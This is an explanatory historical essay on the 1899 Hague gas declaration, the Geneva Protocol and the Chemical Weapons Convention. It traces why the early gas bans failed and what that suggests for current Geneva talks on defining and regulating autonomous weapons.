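# Why early chemical weapons bans failed, and what that suggests for autonomous weapons

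## What did the gas treaties ban, and what counts as an autonomous weapon?

Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxic effects of a chemical, while ordinary shells and bombs rely on blast and fragments. In 1899 the first Hague Peace Conference, attended by twenty-six states, produced a promise not to fire gas shells, before any army had used modern industrial gas in battle. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine outside Ypres in Belgium, and both sides went on using gas until the war ended in 1918. A conference in Geneva banned its use again in 1925. In 1993 governments agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, under international inspection.

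Autonomous weapons select and strike targets without a person making each choice. No treaty deals specifically with them, though diplomats have discussed one in Geneva for more than a decade. Supporters of a treaty often cite the gas treaties as a precedent. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, lists chemical weapons among the arms that treaties have successfully banned or restricted. How useful the precedent is depends on the gas treaty, because they banned quite different things.

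### Four stages of gas law

| Stage | Instrument | What it banned | What it left free | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 stage (1899 to 1915) | Hague Declaration (IV,2), July 1899 | Firing projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas, in wars between parties | Making and storing gas; releasing it by other means; any use once an outside state joined the war | Nobody |
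| 1915 stage (1915 to 1925) | No general rule that worked | Nothing in practice, except that the 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, hold or import gas weapons | Everything, for everyone else | Nobody, outside Germany |
| 1925 stage (1925 to 1993) | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | Using gas or germs in war against another party | Making, storing and selling gas; using it against states outside the Protocol | Nobody |
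| 1993 stage (from 1993; in force from 1997) | Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Developing, making, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals for industry, medicine and other permitted purposes | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

The history was less orderly than the table suggests. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), the 1899 Declaration did not survive the First World War, and the delegates at Geneva in 1925 concluded that no worldwide ban on gas warfare existed. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war, by contrast, treats the same treaties as a single prohibition that international law has recorded since 1899. The 1899 conference also outlawed "poison or poisoned weapons" in a separate convention on land warfare, and its delegates adopted that rule without discussion. Zanders, a historian of chemical warfare,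 argues that they saw poison as old and natural and gas as a product of modern chemistry, so the ancient rule against poison did not settle whether gas was banned.

### Use bans, possession bans and verification

The 1899 Declaration and the Geneva Protocol are both use bans, which forbid states to use a weapon in war but leave them free to make and store it. The Geneva Protocol's full title, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), reflects this limit. A government that joined could still build a gas factory, fill its depots and train its troops without violating the treaty.

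The Protocol's parties also agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders reads this as the language of a contract, which meant that a party attacked with gas by another party could lawfully reply with gas. It also meant that the Protocol did not limit what a party did to a state outside it, a colony or a rebel movement. Several governments made the right to retaliate explicit when they joined. In what lawyers call reciprocity reservations, they declared that their promise would lapse towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules.

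A possession ban prohibits having the weapon at all, in peace as well as war, and the CWC is the model. Article I (*Article I General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) commits each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. Parties must also destroy their existing stocks and chemical weapons factories, and may not make military preparations to use gas. A government therefore cannot lawfully keep a reserve in case the other side cheats, as it could under the Geneva Protocol.

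A state that breaks a ban on use does so in wartime, in front of victims who have every reason to tell the world, whereas it can break a ban on possession in peacetime, inside a factory, without outsiders ever knowing. A possession ban therefore raises the question of how violations will be detected, which a use ban can put off.

Verification means checking whether states comply with a treaty. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook by the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), describes how this works for chemical weapons. States declare what they have, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) assesses the declarations, and its inspectors then visit the declared sites to check that the declarations were accurate. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* summary adds the "challenge inspection", a surprise visit that one party can demand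 of another and that the other has no right to refuse.

A possession ban can exist without verification, though. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to make or hold germ weapons but has no inspectorate. A possession ban can also apply to only some states. The Versailles clauses took gas weapons away from Germany, while the victors of 1918 carried on with their own programmes.

### What it means for a ban to fail

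The claim that the early gas bans failed covers several different outcomes. The clearest is a breach, such as Iraq's use of gas on Iranian troops in the 1980s. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol at the time, and no reading of its text permits that use.

A state can also evade a ban without literally breaking it. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covers "projectiles", but at Ypres the Germans released gas from cylinders and let the wind carry it. The Declaration also covers only projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread gas, which leaves out a shell that spreads gas and does something else. Finally, it had a participation clause, which meant that it bound its parties only in wars among themselves and stopped binding them once a state outside it joined either side.

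In February 1922, at a naval conference in Washington, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty that outlawed gas warfare. Zanders records that all of them ratified it except France, which objected to the treaty's rules on submarines. The gas clause therefore never took effect, although nobody had rejected the gas ban itself. Its wording became the core of the Geneva Protocol three years later.

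A ban is hardest to judge when states obey it for reasons that have little to do with it. The main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas during the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Measured by breaches, that is a success for the 1925 Protocol, but the treaty deserves only part of the credit, and perhaps not much, if the generals held back because they feared retaliation or because gas did not suit the way they fought. The same problem will come up for any rule on autonomous weapons that states appear to respect.

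The Geneva Protocol has been breached, but it has not failed completely. It is still in force, with 147 parties in June 2025, and its prohibitions have not changed since 1925. Zanders credits it with limiting the use of gas in war and with all but preventing the deliberate spread of disease as a weapon. It has also taken on legal functions that were not in the original one-page text. It is now the legal basis for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged gas attacks, and the founding statute of the International Criminal Court uses its language to make gas use a war crime.

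### What an autonomous weapon is

Under most definitions, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Selecting targets distinguishes it from a cruise missile, which flies itself to a target that people chose beforehand. The ICRC points out that because the weapon selects its own targets, its users probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

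In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law professor Sari (2026) gives the Phalanx as the best-known example of an autonomous weapon. The US Navy developed this radar-guided gun to protect ships from incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once the crew switches it on, it searches the sky, detects an object, judges whether it is a threat, tracks it, fires and checks whether it destroyed the target, all without further input from the operator. So autonomous weapons are not new, and some are less alarming than others. A Phalanx shoots mainly at missiles, in places where there are hardly any civilians. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty, does not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

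Software that only advises people falls outside the definition. A program that sifts drone footage and recommends targets to an officer applies no force, though it may influence who is killed, which worries critics. Sari treats such programs as decision-support systems, which are legally distinct from weapons.

The difficult cases lie between the Phalanx and the remote-controlled drone. For example, a pilot might fly a small attack drone by video link and mark a tank on the screen. The drone's software then tracks the tank and steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software is in control at the moment of impact, but a person chose that particular tank. The US Department of Defense calls this a "semi-autonomous" weapon, meaning one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If the order were instead "hit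 any tank in this square", the drone itself would choose the tank, which would make it an autonomous weapon under nearly everyone's definition.

Diplomats in Geneva have spent years debating how to define an autonomous weapon, in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The December 2025 draft in the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person sets the target's parameters, and it need not kill anyone. The American definition lists only two functions, selecting and engaging. Adding "identify" matters because each further function joined with "and" makes it easier to keep a weapon outside the definition by leaving a person in nominal charge of one of them. Sari would rather focus on how the operator and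 machine divide the work.

In September 2026, just before the group adopted its final report, the chair read an interpretation of the definition into the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, a "specific group of targets" means targets that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category, and the system works out which objects belong to it and which to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. The definition therefore covers the drone hunting in its square but not the drone with the marked tank.

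The chair also said that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered wording about a weapon's design purpose or primary function, but did not adopt it. If the first drone's software can lock on to the next similar-looking vehicle after losing the marked tank behind smoke, the drone could remain semi-autonomous for the Pentagon, because the American category depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Under the chair's reading, it could well be an autonomous weapon, even if its crews never use the feature. The 1899 Declaration had tied its ban to purpose with the words "sole object".

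This wording is not law, and the chair called it a working characterization. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had praised the July draft of the definition as "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. Others doubt that there is much agreement behind the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what the term means, and the international law blog EJIL: Talk! subtitled its post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) "Consensus Without Agreement?"

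### The CCW and its consensus rule

The GGE belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 that now has 128 parties. Its rules are in separate protocols, each on one type of weapon, and states choose which protocols to accept. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists protocols on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons, among others. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and the ICRC often cites it because it came before armies had used such lasers widely. The protocols mostly restrict use, and none has an inspectorate like the OPCW. Iran, Indonesia, North Korea and Syria are among the states outside the Convention, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

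The parties decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no party formally objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. A state can also accept a text while stating how it interprets it. Before the GGE adopted its report, for example, Türkiye put on record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

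The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, from a preparatory meeting the week after, clearly shows the effect on drafting. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report but said in the same speech that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It could do both because the group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The phrase leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or something even looser.

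The GGE can only make recommendations. The parties to the Convention, who also decide by consensus, must give a body a mandate to negotiate a treaty and then adopt any resulting protocol, so a single objector can block either step. In November 2026 the parties gave no such mandate because of US and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

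Campaigners have long objected to the CCW's consensus rule. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes consensus as "a veto rule" and calls for moving the subject to a more democratic forum. Britain and Russia told the preparatory meeting that the CCW is the right place for it. Both positions rest on the fact that the states with the most advanced weapons take part in the CCW and cannot be outvoted there. Moving to a forum that votes would remove the veto, but those states could then stay away, and a rule would not bind them if they did.

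## Why did the 1899 gas declaration fail in 1915?

The Hague conference of 1899 did not require consensus, so the gas declaration passed despite the opposition of the United States. Russia, which had called the conference in the hope of slowing the arms race, first wanted a ban on explosives more powerful than those already in service. *The Two Hague Conferences* (Hull, 1908) recounts how that plan failed in the subcommission on naval matters. Siam's delegate argued that explosives gave small countries a special means of defence, and the British and French admirals did not want the ban either. The Russian delegate, Captain Scheine, dropped it and proposed instead to ban shells that spread asphyxiating or harmful gases.

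Count Soltyk of Austria-Hungary pointed out that every explosive gives off some harmful gas. Scheine answered that he meant only projectiles made to spread gas, not those that happened to release it when they burst. Delegates from six countries, including Britain and France, then spoke for the ban. They compared gas shells to poisoning an enemy's drinking water and thought suffocation crueller than death by a bullet. They also warned that gas fired into a besieged city would kill more civilians than ordinary shells would.

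Only the American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, voted against the declaration. Mahan, a famous naval strategist, insisted that the minutes record his reasons. He said that nobody had a working gas shell, so nobody could know whether it would be decisive or would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. He thought people could vote intelligently on gas shells only after somebody had made one. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy now used them. He also found it illogical to object to gassing men when everyone accepted that a torpedo might sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred.

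The U.S. secretary of state raised a different doubt in his instructions to the delegation, questioning whether such an agreement would hold given the temptations of war. Ambassador Andrew White, who led the delegation, privately disagreed with Mahan. He wrote in his diary that gas bombs could kill women and children in towns, while torpedoes struck only warships, but he did not feel that a layman could oppose the leading naval experts of the time.

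Six of the states in favour of the Declaration had made their votes conditional on unanimity, and the chairman begged Mahan, who had voted against it, to change his mind. Mahan refused on principle. Britain, which had argued for the ban, then voted against it in the final session because it was not unanimous. The other twenty-four states signed. The German delegate was among those who thought chemicals might make war more humane, according to Zanders, but he did not block the Declaration, and Germany ratified it in September 1900. Britain joined in 1907, leaving the United States as the only state from the 1899 conference that had not.

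That same year General George Davis, the US Army's senior lawyer, reviewed the 1899 texts for the American delegates to a second Hague conference. In *Rules of War on Land*, he reported that there were no gas shells and that, as far as he could learn, no government had looked into making them. He advised the delegates to support dropping the Declaration if anyone proposed revising it, and otherwise not to raise the matter.

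### What the Declaration bound states to do

The ban is one sentence about projectiles whose sole object is to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The naval officers who drafted it were arguing about guns and explosives at the time, which probably explains why they wrote about projectiles and did not consider other ways of releasing gas.

The word "sole" answers Soltyk's objection but goes further than Scheine's reply to him. Scheine wanted to exempt shells that gave off gas by accident, whereas "sole" also exempts a shell deliberately built both to wound with fragments and to spread gas. Many English versions wrongly omit the word, including the one Hull printed in 1908 and the one the British war minister read to the House of Lords in 1915. The authentic French text has *but unique*, which Davis translated as "sole purpose".

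The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* applied only to wars among its parties, and a party could leave only a year after giving written notice. To be free of it at Ypres in April 1915, Germany would have had to give notice by April 1914, before the war began. Neither Germany nor any other party gave notice.

The Declaration still bound Germany at Ypres on 22 April 1915, because all ten states then at war were parties to it. Its participation clause released everyone once an outside state joined the war, which would have given Germany a better excuse than any argument about projectiles. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France and Belgium ratified on 4 September 1900, Japan and Montenegro that October, Serbia in 1901, and the Ottoman Empire and Britain in the summer of 1907. The Netherlands keeps the official list of parties, which appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration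 concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. (The list now shows Montenegro only as a new state that joined in 2007, but the old kingdom had ratified too.)

The Declaration would have lapsed before the attack if Britain had not joined it in 1907, because Britain's entry into the war in August 1914 would have released every other party. Some accounts, including Mattox's *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, wrongly say that Japan never ratified it. If that were true, the Declaration would have lapsed when Japan entered the war in August 1914, eight months before the attack, but the Dutch list dates Japan's ratification to 6 October 1900. The clause took effect in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States joined the war. By then both sides had been using gas for well over a year.

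### The older rule against poison

Gas might also have broken Article 23 of the Hague Regulations, the code of land warfare that the same conference adopted. Article 23 forbids armies "to employ poison or poisoned arms" or to use weapons that cause needless injury. Unlike the Declaration, it is not limited to projectiles whose sole object is to spread gas.

The rule against poison was far older than the conference. France and the Holy Roman Empire had agreed in 1675 not to use poisoned bullets against each other. The US Army's code of 1863 prohibited poison outright and rejected the usual excuse, stating that military necessity "does not admit of the use of poison in any way". In 1907, Davis quoted that code, described the prohibitions in Article 23 as matters on which civilised nations generally agreed, and saw no reason to revise them. He was much less enthusiastic about the gas declaration,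 which was only eight years old.

Historians disagree about whether Article 23 covered gas. Mattox writes that hardly anyone disputed that the gases of the First World War were poison in the relevant sense, while Zanders holds that the delegates of 1899 saw poison and gas as separate things. The comparison with poisoned drinking water fits either view, because people compare things they consider similar but not identical. Governments' statements in 1915 are better evidence, and they favour Zanders.

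### From tear gas to chlorine

The French army was the first to use gas in the war. According to Faith in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, it used rifle grenades filled with tear gas in August 1914, and they were extremely ineffective. A rifle grenade is a projectile, but it was open to argument whether tear gas was "deleterious".

In September some in the German military suggested making weapons from the by-products of explosives manufacture. They feared that explosives would run short if the war dragged on and the Allied blockade cut off imported nitrates, and the plan also suited the chemical companies (Renn, introduction to Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, 2017). The chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, took up the idea and set up a commission, which the chemist Fritz Haber later joined.

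In October 1914 German guns fired shrapnel shells with an added irritant at the British at Neuve-Chapelle. Because spreading gas was not the shells' sole object, a strict reader of the Declaration could call them lawful. They had so little effect that their legality was hardly tested. On 31 January 1915 the Germans fired about 18,000 shells of another kind at the Russians at Bolimów, but the weather was so cold that these failed too.

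By then the armies in the west had dug in, and neither side could break through. Falkenhayn later wrote that ordinary weapons "often failed completely" against trenches, and that Germany needed something better that would not overload its war industry. Haber urged him to use chlorine released from cylinders and carried by the wind, which required no shells.

Some German officers disliked the plan. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army in the west, pointed out that the wind there usually blows towards the German lines, so the Allies would gain more from gas once they had copied it. The infantry resented carrying the cylinders into the front trenches and then waiting days for the wind to turn. Falkenhayn did not expect much from the attack, which he wanted chiefly to distract attention from the troops he was moving east to Galicia.

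On 22 April 1915 the Germans opened 5,730 gas cylinders along about six kilometres of front near Ypres. The British had known of the preparations for several days but had assumed the attempt would fail. French and Algerian troops took the worst of the gas, and many panicked and ran. The Germans captured more than 1,800 men, 51 guns, and ground they would hold for two and a half years, but they had no reserves ready to push further. Two days later they used gas again, but Canadian troops with improvised protection gave up only a little ground. Four more gas attacks in May did not take Ypres.

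Historians still dispute how many men died on 22 April. Allied wartime accounts put the number at about 5,000, but later historians have argued for a much lower figure, perhaps around a thousand. The Allies could not count many of the victims because the Germans had overrun the ground where they lay, and Allied governments had a strong motive to make the attack look as bad as possible. The higher figure still appears in popular histories.

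### The argument over cylinders

Germany argued that it had not broken the Declaration because its troops had released the gas from canisters instead of firing it in projectiles. Mattox calls this hair-splitting, but the argument is correct on a literal reading of the Declaration, and the Allies had some trouble answering it.

On 28 April, Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, reminded the House of Lords that Germany had signed the Declaration, and he read out its text, according to the New Zealand Times' *Asphyxiating Gases* (1915). His version lacked the word "sole" but included "projectiles", and he did not try to explain how that word could cover a gas cloud released from a cylinder.

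On 18 May 1915, Mr Denman, a member of the Commons, asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gases "except when emitted from a projectile" (Hansard, 1915). H. J. Tennant, the under-secretary for war, conceded that the Declaration's terms covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas. But he argued that, obviously, "the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition", not the means of spreading them.

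This is a sensible way to read a treaty, and it fits the 1899 debate, in which the delegates talked about suffocation and besieged cities and showed no special interest in shells. But Denman had asked about any convention at all. Article 23 was the natural answer, because it banned poison outright and did not mention projectiles, yet Tennant did not bring it up. If the British government had thought that this ban plainly covered chlorine, he would probably have said so.

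If Tennant was right that the means of release did not matter, a British chlorine cloud would break the Declaration just as a German one had, unless Britain could justify it as retaliation. The government was already discussing such an attack.

### Retaliation and gas shells

Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, wanted to retaliate with gas and "stick at nothing". The British cabinet took several meetings to agree. The French army made its decision largely without the politicians. Lieutenant General Sir Charles Ferguson, a British corps commander, called gas a cowardly form of warfare, but wrote that Britain could not win without killing or disabling more men than it lost, and that if this meant copying the enemy's weapons, "we must not refuse to do so".

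The British first used chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, releasing it from about 5,500 cylinders. Sir Douglas Haig, whose First Army carried out the attack, had been unhappy with the plan but came to believe the attack should not go ahead without gas. That morning there was hardly any wind. The officer in charge of the gas companies noted in his diary that conditions were very unfavourable but that the battle could not wait. The cloud helped two divisions advance, but elsewhere it hung over the British trenches. In three days British gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven.

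Germany's whole legal defence rested on the cylinder, but cylinders proved more useful to the British. They launched about 150 of the 220 recorded gas-cloud attacks, compared with 50 by the Germans and 20 by the French. The prevailing wind favoured the British, as Rupprecht had feared.

Artillery, however, delivered about 85 per cent of the poison gas used in the war. Shells depended less on the weather than cylinders did and were much easier to aim. The French were firing phosgene shells by February 1916, and the Germans responded with a lethal gas shell of their own in March. These shells did little except spread gas, so they fell squarely within the 1899 ban. By the armistice, about half of the shells that German guns fired were gas shells, as were about a third of French shells, a quarter of British shells and a fifth of American shells.

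The exact number of gas casualties is unknown. Faith gives 496,000 dead and wounded for France, Germany, Britain and the United States together, but warns that the wartime records behind such figures are inaccurate. Mattox gives roughly 1.29 million casualties for the whole war, of whom about 93 per cent survived. Russian losses, for which estimates vary widely, account for much of the difference.

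### Why the ban collapsed

The order of events counts against the most common explanation for the failure, which is that the declaration's wording left a loophole. The German army had already fired irritant shells, and it turned to cylinders after those had failed. The loophole explanation is popular because the German defence depended on it, but Renn says people used the loopholes after the war to justify what they had done. Mattox dates the canister argument to the early days of gas warfare, but even then it was a defence of the attack, so it is poor evidence of why Germany launched it.

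The gas declaration could have been worded better. In 1899 another American delegate, Captain Crozier, objected to a declaration against expanding bullets because it described how a bullet was made, and a designer could easily avoid the description and produce something worse. He told the conference there was "always danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details" and proposed a ban on any bullet that caused needlessly cruel wounds, whatever its design. The conference voted him down. Crozier was not discussing the gas declaration, but it had the same weakness. A ban on spreading poison gas by any means would have covered Ypres.

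A broader ban probably would not have prevented the first gas attack in 1915. A broad rule that clearly covered gas would have removed Germany's excuse and given officers like Rupprecht a stronger case against using gas, but Falkenhayn was not relying on the law. No such rule existed in 1915, so the evidence is indirect. Article 23 was broad and did not prevent the attack, but governments did not agree that its rule about poison applied to gas. Gas shells are weaker evidence. The 1899 declaration plainly prohibited them and every major army fired them anyway, but by 1916 each side could call its shells retaliation. Their use therefore shows only that the wording made little difference once somebody had broken the ban.

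Military need explains more, especially the timing. The parties to the Declaration had lost nothing by signing, because none of them had the weapon they were giving up. Mahan and Davis both saw this and considered it a reason not to have a ban. The ban was first tested when gas worked and an army badly wanted a new weapon, and both happened within months of each other in the winter of 1914 to 1915. Germany had the largest chemical industry in the world and was worried about running out of explosives, so it had more reason to try gas than its enemies did.

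The German command treated the gas attack at Ypres as a diversion and kept no reserves to follow it up, which suggests it did not believe the war depended on gas. Gas might help and required little commitment. This is reason to doubt that states will break such bans only in desperation.

The Declaration also set no penalty for a breach and named no one to judge one, so a country that broke it faced only the punishment its victims could inflict. Inspectors would have made little difference in 1915, because Germany was free to make as much chlorine as it liked and released it in full view of the enemy.

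Lawyers of the time expected the victims to retaliate in kind. Davis thought an army could refuse to take prisoners if its enemy did, and he called retaliation the most potent legal means a belligerent had of making its enemy obey the law again. The threat of retaliation with gas was weak because the Allied chemical industries were far behind Germany's, and Britain needed five months to respond. When retaliation came, it did not restore the rule. Each side treated the other's gas as a reason to use more, and Mattox writes that both argued the law no longer applied because the enemy had gone first. The French tear gas grenades of 1914 gave Germany's argument some support.

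The United States was the obvious outsider to punish a violation, since it was neutral and both sides wanted to keep it friendly. The Allies denounced the Ypres attack partly with American opinion in mind. But because of Mahan's opposition, the United States had never accepted the Declaration, so it was badly placed to punish anyone for breaking it.

Finally, gas may not yet have carried enough of a stigma. The evidence is mixed. Many people were disgusted. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, wrote in his diary two days after the attack that he was not pleased with the idea of poisoning men, and predicted that the world would rage about it and then imitate it. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major whose regiment suffered badly from gas near Ypres, called it the most barbarous act known in modern warfare. But he concluded that his regiment would take no more prisoners, and did not ask whether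 Britain should refrain from using gas. Others saw nothing special about gas. "All war is foul," wrote George Ramage, a Scottish lance corporal, who asked why anyone should object to gas and not to bullets. Mahan had made the same point at The Hague.

Most of the revulsion in 1915 was directed at the Germans for using gas, and little of it at the gas itself, so it led more to retaliation than to restraint. When the British cabinet was deciding whether to copy the Germans, misgivings about gas delayed the decision by only a few meetings. Attitudes changed somewhat during the war, and in 1919 Winston Churchill, by then Britain's war minister, complained in a memorandum that he did not understand "this squeamishness about the use of gas".

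## Why did the 1925 Geneva Protocol ban only the use of gas?

The leading powers took ten years after the chlorine attack at Ypres to agree on a new international rule against gas, and for most of that time they were in no hurry. The ICRC publicly appealed for a ban in February 1918, but both sides questioned the ICRC's motives. According to Zanders, soldiers by then saw gas as one nuisance among many, along with rats, rain and shelling, and good masks and training protected them from its worst effects.

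After the war, officers who wanted to keep gas used the casualty lists to argue that it was more humane than bullets and shells. Britain had officially recorded 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062 had died. That is about 3 per cent, far lower than the death rate from bullets and shell fragments. Records that governments released much later showed that the official lists had left out whole categories of gas casualties.

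### Disarming Germany alone

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in June 1919, dealt with gas in two articles. Article 171 forbade Germany to make or import gas, or any materials "specially intended" for making, storing or using it, on the premise that using gas in war was already illegal. Article 172 gave Germany three months to disclose what explosives and gases it had used or prepared, and how it made them. Zanders considers these the first treaty provisions to ban the manufacture and import of gas outright, and sees Article 172 as the beginning of the declarations that modern disarmament treaties require.

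The Allies' motives were partly commercial. In April 1919 Britain proposed that Germany hand over every chemical process behind its war production, including factory drawings and research reports. Germany had close to a world monopoly in dyes and some medicines, and chemical companies in the Allied countries lobbied hard for the plan. President Woodrow Wilson opposed it because he thought the Europeans were using the peace talks for economic gain. Britain then drafted a provision letting the Allies inspect German plants, but the negotiators left inspection out of Article 172. France had already expressed grave doubts that anyone could verify disarmament.

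The Treaty of Versailles did not require the victors to disarm. But the preamble to its military clauses presented German disarmament as a step towards limiting "the armaments of all nations". This was awkward for governments that wanted to keep their own gas, because smaller countries could now ask why the rule imposed on Germany should not apply to everyone.

### The League's officers

The question came up in the League of Nations, which the Versailles Treaty had set up to keep the peace. The League had no mandate to write laws of war, and many delegates also thought that an organisation meant to abolish war should not spend its time on how armies fought.

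Britain raised the question of gas at the League of Nations in 1920, and the League's Council passed it to a commission of military, naval and air officers from its member states. The officers called gas "fundamentally cruel", but no more so than some other common methods of warfare if armies used it only on combatants. They said using it on civilians would be "barbarous and inexcusable". They added that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

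Their distinction between soldiers and civilians soon became hard to defend, because the commission's own president conceded that gas could not be kept within a defined area. Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician then representing South Africa, pointed out the contradiction. He wanted the League to ask scientists to publish their discoveries about war gases, because he thought nobody would use a weapon that had no secrets. A League committee replied that it knew of no way to persuade scientists to do this.

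### The Washington conference

The United States had refused to join the League, and in November 1921 it held its own conference on naval arms in Washington. The five main naval powers (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) set up a small subcommittee of experts on gas. On 6 January 1922 it gave advice that would have made gas a lawful weapon against soldiers.

In the memorandum, which Zanders prints, the experts argued that gas was so powerful against an unprepared army that no nation could risk an agreement which "an unscrupulous enemy" might break. They also revived Count Soltyk's 1899 objection that high explosives give off poisonous gases too. Men would therefore be found dead of gas after the first battle of any war, and either side could use this as an excuse to launch a gas attack.

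The experts also said that nobody could supervise research. Nor, they said, could anyone restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because industry used several of them in growing amounts. A few members thought that laws might cap the quantities, but most considered even this impractical. The experts recommended banning gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians, on the same terms as high explosive, with no limit on its use against enemy forces.

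The American, British and French members were sure that armies could confine gas to military targets. The Japanese and Italian members were less sure, which the memorandum attributed to their knowing less about gas.

The American delegation overruled the subcommittee, including its own experts, who had firmly favoured gas. President Harding had appointed an advisory committee from prominent American organisations to connect the conference with the public. The committee wanted gas abolished altogether, and considered it no better than poisoning wells. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a post on Zanders's blog The Trench, reports that the navy's senior advisory board agreed. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, then proposed a resolution that took its description of gas from Article 171 of the Versailles Treaty. The other four powers accepted it the next day.

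Root's text banned all use of gas in war and did not mention production. In effect, the delegates accepted the experts' finding that production could not be controlled but rejected their conclusion that a ban on use was therefore hopeless. The Geneva Protocol later also banned use without restricting production.

Root granted that governments would break such rules under the stress of war, but he thought world opinion would punish the offender with "national ruin". The record of 1915 gave this view little support. Sir Robert Borden of Canada, who expected less, wrote that the rule would not stop countries preparing for gas warfare, but that this was no reason not to condemn it.

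*Ban on War Gas Opposed* (Evening Post, March 1922) reported harsher opinions. One expert complained that the Hague ban had only given "our enemies" a weapon "which we lacked". A Professor Behal thought it impossible to control a country's chemical industry and would rather have banned war itself.

France's refusal to ratify the Washington treaty, over its rules on submarines, also kept countries beyond the original five from joining. The United States had promised to invite every other country once the treaty was in force, which required France's ratification. The League of Nations Assembly had already asked for League members to be urged to accept it. Colombia then suggested that the League draw up its own convention. Norway objected that people could abolish war but not make it humane, and the Assembly sent the matter to a commission. Five Central American states adopted a version of the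 treaty's gas rule in 1923, but it applied only among themselves.

The League's other effort was a report on future gas and germ warfare, for which it consulted chemists and bacteriologists. When a member of parliament asked in May 1924 what was being done to prevent gas warfare, the British government could point only to the Washington treaty and this unfinished report, as Hansard (1924) records. The League approved the report later that year but never officially published it.

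### An American proposal on trade

The 1925 ban came out of a conference called to write a treaty on the international arms trade. Forty-four delegations met in Geneva on 4 May. An earlier arms trade treaty had failed mainly because the United States would not ratify it, so the League worked hard to get the Americans to attend.

The draft did not mention gas. On 7 May Theodore Burton, the congressman who led the American delegation, proposed that the parties ban the export of gases "intended or designed" for war. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland immediately asked to add germ weapons.

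Burton named two problems with his own proposal. Someone would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and countries that made gas could keep supplying themselves while the rest could no longer buy it.

### The dual-use problem

The draft treaty sorted guns into lists that separated military weapons from civilian ones such as hunting rifles. This method did not work for chemicals because the same compound could have both military and civilian uses. Zanders argues that diplomats first had to confront this problem, now called the dual-use problem, directly in 1925. Earlier talks had treated gas mainly as a matter of how armies behaved in war, so they did not have to regulate factories.

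The conference's military committee relied on the scientists the League had consulted. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) reprints long passages from the debate. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France said that most of the substances involved were common materials that industry made in large quantities, and that making war gas differed little from making medicines. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University said that a chemical factory could be converted "almost overnight", so any country with a strong chemical industry would frighten its neighbours. Colonel Réquin of France thought a treaty might at most ban the export of shells already filled with gas.

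Still, the negotiators had words for the line they wanted to draw. Article 171 had used "specially intended", and Burton's draft used "intended or designed". Both phrases define the ban by purpose, as does the modern treaty's general purpose criterion, which League committees began to work out after 1925. But outsiders had no way to tell what a factory or a shipment was for. The Allies had accepted that difficulty when the ban applied to German factories.

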